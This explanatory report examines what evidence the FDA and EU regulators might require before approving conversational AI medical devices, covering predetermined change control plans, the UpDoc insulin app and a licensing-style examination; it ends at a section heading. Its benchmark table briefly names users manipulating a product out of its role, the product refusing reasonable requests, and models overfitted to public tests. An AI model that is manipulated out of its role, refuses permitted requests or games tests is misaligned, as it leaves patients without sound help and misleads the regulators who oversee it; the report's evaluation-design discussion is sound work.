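# What evidence should regulators require before approving AI systems with open-ended, changing outputs?

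## What regulators ask for as proof, and why conversational AI is hard to fit

Premarket approval bars a company from selling a product until a public authority has examined evidence about it and given permission. Governments require it for medicines, medical devices, aircraft and other goods whose faults could hurt many people before anyone noticed a pattern. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles it for drugs and medical devices. The FDA's permissions have different legal names, such as clearance, grant and approval, but all are approvals in the ordinary sense, because the agency reviews evidence and decides whether the product may be sold.

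Conversational AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fit this practice badly. People ask them about symptoms, medicines and much else, their answers vary, and developers keep changing the models. Medicine is a good field for studying this problem because the FDA has written standards of proof and has begun to ask publicly how they might apply to generative AI, which produces new text or images.

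### The burden of proof and the intended use

The developer carries the burden of proof. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* bars anyone from bringing a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, which must contain full reports of the investigations into the drug's safety. For devices, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 860.7* (2012) makes each manufacturer and importer responsible for supplying adequate evidence. An absence of known harm therefore counts for little if the maker has not looked for it.

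The regulator judges that evidence against the product's intended use, meaning the purpose, users and conditions for which the maker offers it. A thermometer, for example, does not have to detect pneumonia. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, describes intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The maker's statements, the product's design or the way it is distributed can show that intent.

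The intended use determines whether software is a medical device, how much risk the regulator assigns to it, and which studies are relevant. The FDA briefing gives an example of how generative AI can take a product beyond its intended use. An app that looks up reported interactions between a herb and a drug is low-risk software that the agency generally leaves alone. If a developer rebuilds the app on a generative model and keeps the same stated purpose, it may start steering patients towards a different combination of herb and drug, which the label does not cover.

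### Two legal standards

Device law requires "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective, and the FDA may rely only on "valid scientific evidence" to decide whether a maker has provided it. The Code of Federal Regulations defines both phrases. A device is reasonably safe when its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, for its intended uses and with adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also show the absence of unreasonable risk. A device is reasonably effective when it will give "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the target population.

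Valid scientific evidence includes well-controlled investigations, partially controlled studies, trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories and significant human experience with a device already on sale. It excludes isolated case reports, random experience and unsubstantiated opinion. Proof of effectiveness should rest mainly on well-controlled investigations, though the agency may accept other valid evidence where that requirement does not reasonably apply. For the riskiest devices, the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* also requires the agency to consider whether controls after release could reduce the effectiveness data it would otherwise demand.

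Under the device rules, a well-controlled investigation must use a test device that is "standardized in its composition or design and performance". A company that makes scanners can meet this condition by building them all alike. But if a developer updates a chatbot halfway through a study, it is hard to say which product the study tested.

Drug law sets a different standard, "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, quotes the statute, which requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug will have its claimed effect under the labelled conditions of use. The controls are meant to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous recovery, placebo effects and biased observation. One such trial can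 be enough if confirmatory evidence supports it. Even after the applicant shows effectiveness, the agency must still find that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The device standard, which medical AI software has to meet, thus leaves more room for unusual kinds of evidence. The law firm Covington concludes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA does not appear to plan a separate evidentiary standard for generative AI. If Covington is right, the open question is what evidence could satisfy the existing wording.

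### Three routes to market for devices

The FDA sorts devices into Classes I, II and III in order of increasing risk. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. Devices in the higher classes have three main routes to market.

Premarket notification, known as 510(k), is for low- to moderate-risk devices that resemble one already legally on sale. The maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one in intended use, technology and tested performance. This may be difficult to show for a generative product, because the FDA expects that comparing it with a non-generative device would probably raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

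De Novo classification is for low- to moderate-risk devices that have no such precedent. Under federal regulations (eCFR), a maker can apply after the FDA rejects a claim of equivalence, or apply directly if it finds no suitable device for comparison. The FDA can attach special controls to moderate-risk devices, such as performance standards or surveillance after release.

Premarket approval, in the narrow legal sense, applies to high-risk (Class III) devices. These include devices that support or sustain life, or that may carry an unreasonable risk of injury, when lesser controls cannot provide enough assurance. The maker must normally produce clinical evidence for the device itself, rather than just show that it resembles an older product.

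### Three properties that people run together

Critics who doubt that AI systems fit approval processes often call the systems "unpredictable". The word covers three separate properties: outputs vary between runs, the range of possible inputs and outputs has no practical limit, and the systems change over time.

Variation between runs is the best understood. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

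p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature, *T*, sets how evenly the probability is spread, and a pseudo-random draw then picks the token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service system choosing among four next steps with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, looking up the order has a probability of 0.637 and escalating the case has 0.202. At 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869. The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens already chosen, so one different draw can change the rest of the answer.

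On most public services, the same prompt can produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes the system take the top-scoring token every time. Servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch depends on traffic and affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the system picks.

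The AI company Thinking Machines measured the effect in 2025. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, its researchers gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the underlying routines so that batch size no longer changed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers matched. The rewritten routines were slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two repeatable versions. Batch effects were still a problem in 2026, when *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* described them as large enough to invalidate benchmark results that ignore them.

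Variation between runs is therefore largely an engineering and cost problem. A regulator could require developers to switch off the variation, or to repeat each test often enough to measure how much the results vary.

If a developer switched off the randomness, the same words would always get the same answer. But one patient might type "my chest feels tight" and another "tightness in my chest since lunch", and the FDA warns that slight changes in phrasing can produce different responses. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens. Most of those would be gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. The FDA calls it unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input.

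Even if a product gave repeatable answers, it could still change from one month to the next. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that device review evaluates a product at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely unchanged. Generative products often rely on models that their developers intend to change quickly and often. A device maker may have built on another company's foundation model (a large general-purpose model) and have little control over its updates. Performance can also drift without an update, as patients and patterns of use change. As of November 2024, the FDA had never authorised a device whose model kept learning in use.

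A real product can have some of these properties without the others. A scan-reading program that its maker retrains every quarter changes over time, but it can still be repeatable and narrow in purpose. A frozen chatbot run at temperature zero with fixed batching is stable and repeatable, but nobody can list everything users will say to it. Repeated runs deal with variation, and version control at least makes change visible. Open-endedness has no remedy that simple, and it causes most of the difficulty in deciding what evidence to require.

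### A scan and a conversation

Suppose a program reads chest scans and reports whether a disease is present. Its maker tests it on scans from 1,000 patients of the kind it will be used on. The program flags 90 of the 100 patients who have the disease, a sensitivity of 90%, and clears 855 of the 900 who don't, a specificity of 95%. Standard statistical methods give uncertainty ranges of roughly 83% to 94% for the sensitivity and 93% to 96% for the specificity.

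A regulator can use those two numbers to work out much of what will happen elsewhere. In a clinic where one patient in a hundred has the disease, about 15% of flagged scans will be true cases if the program performs as it did in the test. The regulator can decide whether that is acceptable and write the answer into the label.

The method works because the patients form a definable population from which the maker can draw a fair sample, doctors can establish the correct answer for each scan by other means, and the program can give only two outputs. The scan also stays the same whatever the program reports. The method does not depend on having few possible inputs, since a scan has far more possible pixel patterns than any test could cover.

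A twenty-turn conversation about chest pain has none of these conveniences. What the user says depends on the chatbot's earlier replies, so a user who gets a reassuring reply may never mention the pain in their left arm. If users had only four materially different things to say at each turn, about 1.1 trillion conversations would be possible, and a test of 10,000 would cover about one in a hundred million of them. A random sample could still estimate an average without covering everything, as it does for scans. But before release there are no real conversations with the new product to sample, so testers have to invent them.

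Scoring is no easier, because the chatbot might recommend an ambulance at turn two or at turn eighteen, or give the right advice alongside a dangerous suggestion about medication. An evaluator can reduce each conversation to a single outcome, such as whether the chatbot ever told a patient with a heart attack to seek emergency care, and compute a sensitivity from it. That figure would be useful, but it would leave out the delay and the bad advice about medication, and it would apply only to the simulated patients in the test. The FDA has conceded much of this, saying that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices (as quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

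### Where things stand in December 2026

The FDA has no general authority over AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency can regulate only software functions that meet the legal definition of a device, and Congress has excluded several kinds, including administrative software, general wellness tools and some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Foundation models are generally not devices, because their developers do not offer them for a specific medical purpose. A company that builds a diagnostic product on such a model does need to satisfy the agency, so the same model output can be regulated in one product but not in another.

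The FDA has plenty of experience authorising devices with an AI component. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 on the agency's list in September, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Most came through the 510(k) route, and most are for radiology, cardiology or neurology. But the agency's experience is mostly with devices that read scans. After August 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device.

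General chatbots reach the public without FDA approval, and people use them for health questions anyway. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users reported using one for mental health. Under current rules, a company that builds a narrow medical chatbot and states its purpose faces a heavier burden of proof than one that offers a general chatbot and makes no medical claim.

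Regulators and researchers have put forward five ways of producing evidence that might suit such systems:

- Approve a bounded product with a narrow purpose and agree in advance which changes its maker may make, the approach closest to existing device law, which already allows such agreements.
- Examine the system somewhat as licensing bodies examine clinicians, an idea that the FDA floated in its August 2026 discussion paper.
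- Require controlled trials that may adapt as data come in, by rules fixed before they start.
- Accept more uncertainty before release in return for close monitoring in use.
- Require the developer to argue a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

One objection to all five is that general models should not need approval, and that regulation should instead apply to particular uses and harms.

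## Approving a bounded product and agreeing its changes in advance

One answer is to leave device law as it is and fit the product to it. The argument is that a test result is meaningful only for a defined task, as it was for the chest scans, so a company that wants to sell a conversational product for a medical purpose should narrow the product until it can define success and failure, and then test the product against those definitions.

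A product with a narrow purpose can still change. If every retraining needs a new application, companies have a reason to keep selling an old version while patients, equipment and clinical practice change. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, this often happens in Europe, where the cost of a new assessment leads manufacturers to sell AI devices with fixed models.

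The regulator can solve this by reviewing planned changes along with the product. In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the maker lists the changes it expects to make, the tests for each one and the result each test must reach. If the regulator authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application.

This arrangement needs no new standard of proof, because the FDA must still find the device safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to an older one, with every listed change included. It also sets the pass marks before anyone sees the results, so a company can't pick a flattering test afterwards. The FDA can enforce the plan because a device that departs from it generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, which exposes the maker to seizure of the product or an injunction.

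### From drug factories to the 2022 statute

Drug manufacturers can already agree some changes with the FDA in advance. A company that wants to move production to another site or replace equipment can submit a comparability protocol, which describes the change and the tests and acceptance criteria that would show it had not adversely affected the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. Once the FDA has approved the protocol, the company can often make the change with less review than it would otherwise need. This is an imperfect precedent for software because a manufacturing change is supposed to leave the drug as it was, whereas retraining a model is usually meant to change how it performs.

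The FDA proposed change control plans for machine-learning software in a 2019 discussion paper and began authorising them before Congress passed legislation on them. In February 2020 it authorised an early example, the plan for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

Congress put the practice into statute in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change that would normally require a new 510(k), or a supplement to a premarket approval, now requires neither if it is consistent with an authorised plan. The device must stay within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predecessor. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require the maker to notify the agency if the device does not function as intended under the plan. Section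 515C covers devices of all kinds but does not mention the De Novo route, for which the FDA expects to write special controls covering the plan.

Most AI devices still lack a predetermined change control plan. The peer-reviewed paper *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices (16.7%) that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices.

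### What goes into a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August, is the current, non-binding guidance for AI devices. It seems to differ little from the December 2024 version it replaced. *RA/QA News Roll*, an industry newsletter from The FDA Group (2025), reported that the agency had removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the same three-part plan in the newer text.

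The plan opens with a description of modifications, in which the maker lists each change in enough detail for someone to test it. The FDA recommends including "only a limited number" of changes. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will apply updates automatically or a person will decide, and whether every customer will get the same version. A hospital might receive a version tuned to its own patients.

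The modification protocol comes next and is the longest part. For each change it covers four matters:

- **Data.** The maker explains where new data will come from, whether they represent the patients who will use the device, and how experts will establish the correct answers (the "reference standard"). It must keep the test data away from the people developing the model, and those data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
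- **Retraining.** The maker says which parts of the model may change, what will trigger retraining, and how it will detect overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere.
- **Performance evaluation.** The maker sets out the study design, the measurements, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria. It compares each new version with the last one and also with the original, which guards against small losses building up over many updates.
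- **Update procedure.** The maker describes how it will install the update, revise the label, tell users what has changed and monitor performance. The agency also asks whether there will be criteria for going back to the earlier version.

The plan ends with an impact assessment, in which the maker compares the device with and without each change, sets out the benefits and risks (including bias), and explains how the tests keep those risks under control. The maker must also consider how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

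Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the company runs the tests, judges the results against the criteria and keeps the records. If the company later applies for another change, it should summarise the updates already made, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. Patients can therefore receive an update whose test results no regulator has seen. The FDA has to trust the company's procedures in a way it would not with a fresh application, and that trust is easier to justify when the tests are simple and the criteria leave little room for judgement.

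### Which changes qualify

The guidance lists three types of change that may be suitable for a plan: improvements in measured performance from retraining on the same kind of data, new sources of input such as another scanner model, and certain changes in use, such as improved performance for a subgroup of the patients already covered. A change in intended use never qualifies. The FDA also considers most changes to a device's indications (the condition and patients it is for) too hard to assess in advance.

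The agency's hypothetical examples show how tightly it limits changes made under a plan. In one, a company makes intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, but the company may not advertise that ability without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another, the maker of software that analyses skin lesions can extend it to additional smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but needs a new submission to use a thermal camera or to offer the product directly to patients.

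Even a listed change falls outside the plan if the maker departs from the specified method. In an example about ventilator settings, a company retrains its model for a group of patients named in the plan but must submit again because it has to use a different reference standard from the one it specified.

If an update misses its acceptance criterion, the maker records the failure and does not release the update. The maker may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

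### A retrained scan reader

The chest-scan program from the previous section illustrates this, again with invented numbers. Its maker has an authorised plan to retrain the model once a year on new scans from the same types of scanner. The locked test set contains scans from 400 patients with the disease and 1,600 without it, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. The plan requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to stay above a floor for both overall sensitivity and overall specificity. For patients over 75, whom the program might serve less well, sensitivity must not fall more than five percentage points below that of the version on sale.

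| Check | Criterion | Version on sale | Retrained version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all patients | Lower limit at least 85% | 360 of 400 (90%) | 372 of 400 (93%), lower limit 90% | Pass |
| Specificity, all patients | Lower limit at least 93% | 1,520 of 1,600 (95%) | 1,528 of 1,600 (95.5%), lower limit 94% | Pass |
| Sensitivity, patients over 75 | No more than 5 points lower | 72 of 80 (90%) | 66 of 80 (82.5%) | Fail |

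The retrained program finds 12 more cases than the old one overall but misses six more among the oldest patients, so the maker cannot release it under the plan. With only 80 patients in that group, some of the extra misses may be due to chance, but the criterion still applies because the maker agreed to it before knowing the result.

The maker can collect more scans from older patients, retrain and try again. But if it keeps testing on the same 2,000 scans, it will gradually learn which changes raise the program's score on those scans, and the results will begin to overstate the program's performance. The FDA therefore asks makers who plan to reuse a test set how they will prevent this.

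Real updates follow much the same pattern. Fibresolve helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and its maker has updated the program under a plan that the FDA authorised with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity endpoints set for the first. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the developers checked subgroups to confirm that the new version was not inferior to the old.

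### Europe's version

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule that applies beyond medicine. Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. But if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

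Medical devices in the EU must also satisfy the Medical Device Regulation, which has no such mechanism, so an update that the AI Act exempts may still need a new assessment under that regulation. A proposed reform of the regulation would close this gap by introducing PCCPs. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* only partly supports this change, because makers of innovative AI devices often don't know when they apply which changes they will want to make. The same objection applies to the American plans.

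### UpDoc: a language model on a short lead

In December 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a diabetes app called UpDoc (K253281), together with a change control plan. The company announced the clearance in June 2026. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), the company describes UpDoc as the first software cleared as a medical device that uses "patient-facing large language models". It is the closest thing so far to a test of the bounded approach on conversational AI.

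The app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician first chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose and the rule for changing the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing or talking to the app. The language model conducts the conversation, but according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a locked, deterministic algorithm calculates how much insulin to recommend, so the same readings under the same treatment plan always produce the same dose.

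By default, the app also limits each adjustment to 20% in either direction. Patients can report any symptom, but if the clinician's plan does not mention it, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

The evidence was correspondingly modest. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists software documentation, cybersecurity information and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. There was no clinical study. The agency was able to find UpDoc substantially equivalent to an older insulin calculator, the d-Nav System, because most of the danger lies in the dose calculation, which works in much the same way in both.

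UpDoc's change control plan keeps the same boundary. Among other changes, the company may add newly approved insulins, languages, dosing options and ways of entering data, and may change screen layouts. Every modification must preserve the "deterministic insulin dosing logic", and the updated software must pass all of its automated tests. Readings imported from another source must match manually entered ones exactly. The published categories do not include replacing the language model, although the model may be the component that changes fastest.

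Neither the decision summary nor the clearance letter and its attachments mention AI or a language model. This probably explains why the US health department could say in September 2026, nine months after this clearance, that the FDA had yet to authorise a generative AI device. The department seems to have been counting devices that the FDA had reviewed as generative AI, and the FDA had reviewed UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. UpDoc's claim is about a component of its product. On that reading the department's statement and UpDoc's claim are both true, but the clearance is weak precedent for a product in which the model itself gives the medical advice.

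The design also leaves room for the app to record a spoken reading incorrectly. If a patient says "one eighteen" and the app records 180, the algorithm will calculate a correct dose for the wrong reading. The limits on each adjustment would reduce the harm, and the FDA accepted the company's studies of use errors. But the public documents don't include a figure for how often the app records spoken readings correctly. A regulator could reasonably ask for one, since this error rate can be measured when the product is bounded.

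### When one change affects every use

UpDoc obtained its clearance by keeping the language model out of the most important decision. A general conversational model has no such separation. Suppose its developer wanted a plan that allowed retraining every few weeks, to make the model better at programming and less likely to flatter its users. The same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, produce its answers about programming, chemotherapy and grief. An adjustment made for one purpose can change answers on other subjects, so the developer could not write the impact assessment the FDA expects, which covers the effects of each change and of all the changes together. The model would also have no defined intended use for the changes to stay within.

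Defenders of the approach reasonably reply that the plan could list tests instead of effects. Retraining a scan reader also changes weights that affect every patient, but its maker has to predict only that the new version will pass certain tests, not what each weight will do. The developer of a general model could likewise commit to several thousand tests covering medicine, law, self-harm and other sensitive subjects, and withhold any update that failed. The guidance offers some support for this, since the FDA accepts that "more comprehensive testing can potentially support a broader set of proposed modifications".

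The more tests an update must pass, the more likely it is to fail one by chance, even if it has done no harm. With 1,000 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of failing a harmless update, such an update would fail ten on average and pass all of them only about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). Real tests of one model would overlap, which makes the figure less extreme, but a developer who had to pass every test would still struggle to release anything. The plan would therefore need to separate, in advance, the few failures that block a release from those that call for investigation, which is difficult but possible.

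The reply works well for a narrow product built on another company's foundation model, because the product's maker can rerun the full list whenever the supplier changes the model, before the change reaches patients. It works less well for the general model itself. Unlike the scan reader's test set, a list of several thousand prompts is not a fair sample of real use, and passing it shows only that the model still handles those prompts. To draw conclusions about other conversations, a regulator would need reason to believe that performance on the chosen tasks carries over to others. Licensing bodies make this assumption when they examine a doctor on a few dozen cases.

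## Examining the system the way clinicians are examined

Medical licensing has always dealt with open-ended work. No licensing board can list everything patients will say to a doctor over a forty-year career, and a doctor may answer the same complaint differently on different days. Boards license doctors anyway, based on medical school, exams that sample a small part of medicine, and years of supervised practice. Boards and employers can then review the doctor's work. People who want to regulate medical AI this way ask why software should have to pass an exhaustive test that no doctor could pass.

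Their approach would also allow uses of a language model that the bounded approach rules out. For example, a company could apply to sell a chatbot that decides whether a patient with chest pain needs an ambulance, provided it did well enough on a carefully chosen sample of cases. UpDoc, by contrast, leaves the insulin dose to a fixed algorithm.

### Proposals to license medical AI

The FDA drew on several academic proposals when it took up the idea in August 2026. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, names three: Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel set out a licensure framework. Eglovitch quotes the FDA as saying that two recent studies found generative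 AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device review. The studies proposed a system modelled on medical training, with licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

Bressman, another advocate of licensing, also wants rigorous training before release and supervision once the systems are in use. In *Should FDA Require Clinical Licensure* (2026), Bressman describes the plan as an alternative to the FDA's existing pathways and complains that widely used AI tools are "skirting any actual regulatory oversight".

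The FDA's version is more cautious. The agency would adapt the way medicine assesses clinicians to fit device law, so a successful company would receive an ordinary device authorisation rather than a licence for its software.

### What the FDA has put forward

The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, has no legal force. The FDA says on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. It asked 26 questions in the paper and accepted comments until 19 October 2026. It received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Covington expects formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA's key guidance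 on earlier kinds of AI came years after its 2019 discussion paper.

The FDA would examine the finished product as people will use it, not just the foundation model. The law firm WSGR explains in *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that prompts, safeguards, information retrieval and the user interface all affect performance. A model's high score on a medical test would therefore not be enough evidence to approve a product built on it.

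How much evidence a company needs would depend on where its product falls on a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the software acts, with four levels: it gives information without directing anyone, directs someone to act, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Innolitics reproduces several of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin or on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high, although the software only provides information in both cases. Among systems that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than one that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

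A conversation can move across the grid. A chatbot may begin by explaining what causes chest pain and end by telling the user to stay at home. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes how the FDA would therefore assess risk over realistic whole conversations. A disclaimer may not lower the risk rating, because Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports the agency's view that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction any less directive.

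The FDA is also considering whether products for patients carry more risk than products for clinicians, because patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, opposes any presumption that they do in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It argues that information for a patient to discuss at a future appointment is much less risky than a recommendation to change a medicine now. That distinction is sound, but the grid can already account for it, since the two outputs differ in both directness and likely harm.

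A bigger weakness is that neither axis measures how often the software is wrong. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the grid resembles the standard method of rating a hazard by its probability and severity, with independence replacing probability because less oversight lets more errors through. But oversight affects only whether someone catches an error. UpDoc's dose calculation is predictable, for example, even though adjusting insulin is one of the FDA's high-risk examples. Regulators therefore need tests to measure how likely a wrong answer is, in addition to using the grid to judge how much it would matter.

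### The examination

Testing before release would have two parts. The first is benchmarking, in which the company runs the product through many test cases without involving patients. The FDA lists ten elements, and a company would choose among them based on the product's use and risk. The tenth applies only to "agentic" products, which carry out tasks in several steps, often with other software.

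| Group | Element | What testers would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon the product refers a worsening case; whether it reassures too readily or sends too many people for care |
| Safety | Keeping to its purpose | Whether users can manipulate it into leaving its role; whether it refuses reasonable requests |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
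| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible readings |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language, users' tendency to over-trust the software |
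| Generalizability | Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, reordered information, long conversations |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| Agentic ability | Planning and acting | Safe plans, noticing when a tool fails, human checks before irreversible steps |

This list covers some of what a single sensitivity figure would miss in the chest-pain conversation. Testers would record whether the chatbot recommended an ambulance and how long it took to do so. A chatbot that sent every user to hospital would catch every heart attack but still do badly, because the FDA also counts needless referrals as a harm.

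The company would fix its methods, scoring rules and acceptance criteria before the test. The scoring rules would be based on clinical guidelines or validated by experts, and the people who apply them should be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA also asks whether outside organisations could run parts of the examination or keep the test questions secret.

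Secrecy matters because a published test may have been in a model's training data. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes an experiment in which Xia and colleagues subtly changed a widely used programming test. Across 51 models, scores fell by 39.4% on average, which suggests that many of the models were overfitted to the original version. The size of the drop may differ in medicine or for newer models, but an examiner who reused public questions would still risk overestimating a model's ability.

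Scoring thousands of long conversations by hand would be slow and expensive, so companies want to use another language model as the grader. The FDA seems open to this. It says its expectations of independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM", which Innolitics, a company that sells such grading systems, takes as permission. Independence is harder to establish between models than between people. Two companies may have trained their models on much of the same text, and the grader may then make the same mistakes it is supposed to catch.

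A fairly accurate grader can also give a poor count of rare failures. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 test conversations contain dangerous advice, and that the grader correctly classifies 95% of the dangerous conversations and 95% of the safe ones. It will flag 19 dangerous conversations and 499 safe ones. Clinicians would have to read all 518 to find the 19, which is still far less work than reading 10,000. They would also need to read a sample of the conversations the grader passed to estimate how many dangerous ones it misses.

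### Clinical confirmation

The second part of the examination, clinical confirmation, checks the product against real or realistic patients and clinicians. The FDA describes five methods, in increasing order of rigour and, broadly, of patients' exposure to the product:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the product on information from past patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, the product runs alongside live care, but the clinicians treating the patient do not see its output.
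3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients, as they do in medical school examinations.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the product's work on real cases, sometimes without knowing which answers are the product's.
5. In a prospective clinical study, the company follows patients as they or their clinicians use the product. Some studies would assign patients at random.

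The FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study, so the choice among the cheaper methods matters. Testing on past records and shadow deployment both work well for a scan reader but are much weaker for a chatbot. A past patient was answering a human clinician's questions, so the record cannot show what that patient would have said to the chatbot. Shadow deployment has the same problem because the patient is still talking to the clinician. Both methods can test the chatbot's next reply at a given point, but not a conversation it has led. For a conversational product, testing with actors therefore seems to be the minimum a regulator should accept. The Chamber has asked the FDA for examples of when shadow testing would be enough, and the FDA could sensibly start with this difference between scan readers and chatbots.

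The regulator also needs to decide what counts as a good result when a question has several acceptable answers. DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two comparators from the discussion paper: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, and "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a system passes. If a chatbot agreed with the panel on 88% of cases and the median clinician agreed on 85%, the chatbot would pass if it had to match the median clinician, but fail if it had to agree with the panel on 95% of cases.

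The FDA raises other possible comparisons. The median clinician could be a generalist or a specialist. If doctors will use the product, the fair test may be how well doctor and software do together. For patients who would otherwise wait months for a specialist or see nobody, the relevant comparison may be with delayed care or no care. This last comparison is realistic for many users, but it is the easiest to beat, and a company could apply it to people who do have a doctor. A regulator that accepted it would need to limit the product's label to patients whose care would otherwise be delayed or absent.

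The agency has not settled how large these studies should be, and Lenz expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the main difficulty. If a chatbot handled 95 of 100 conversations with actors correctly, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%, so the result would not show that the chatbot was better than a clinician who succeeds 90% of the time. A test of this size would also probably miss a mistake that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

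### Supervised practice

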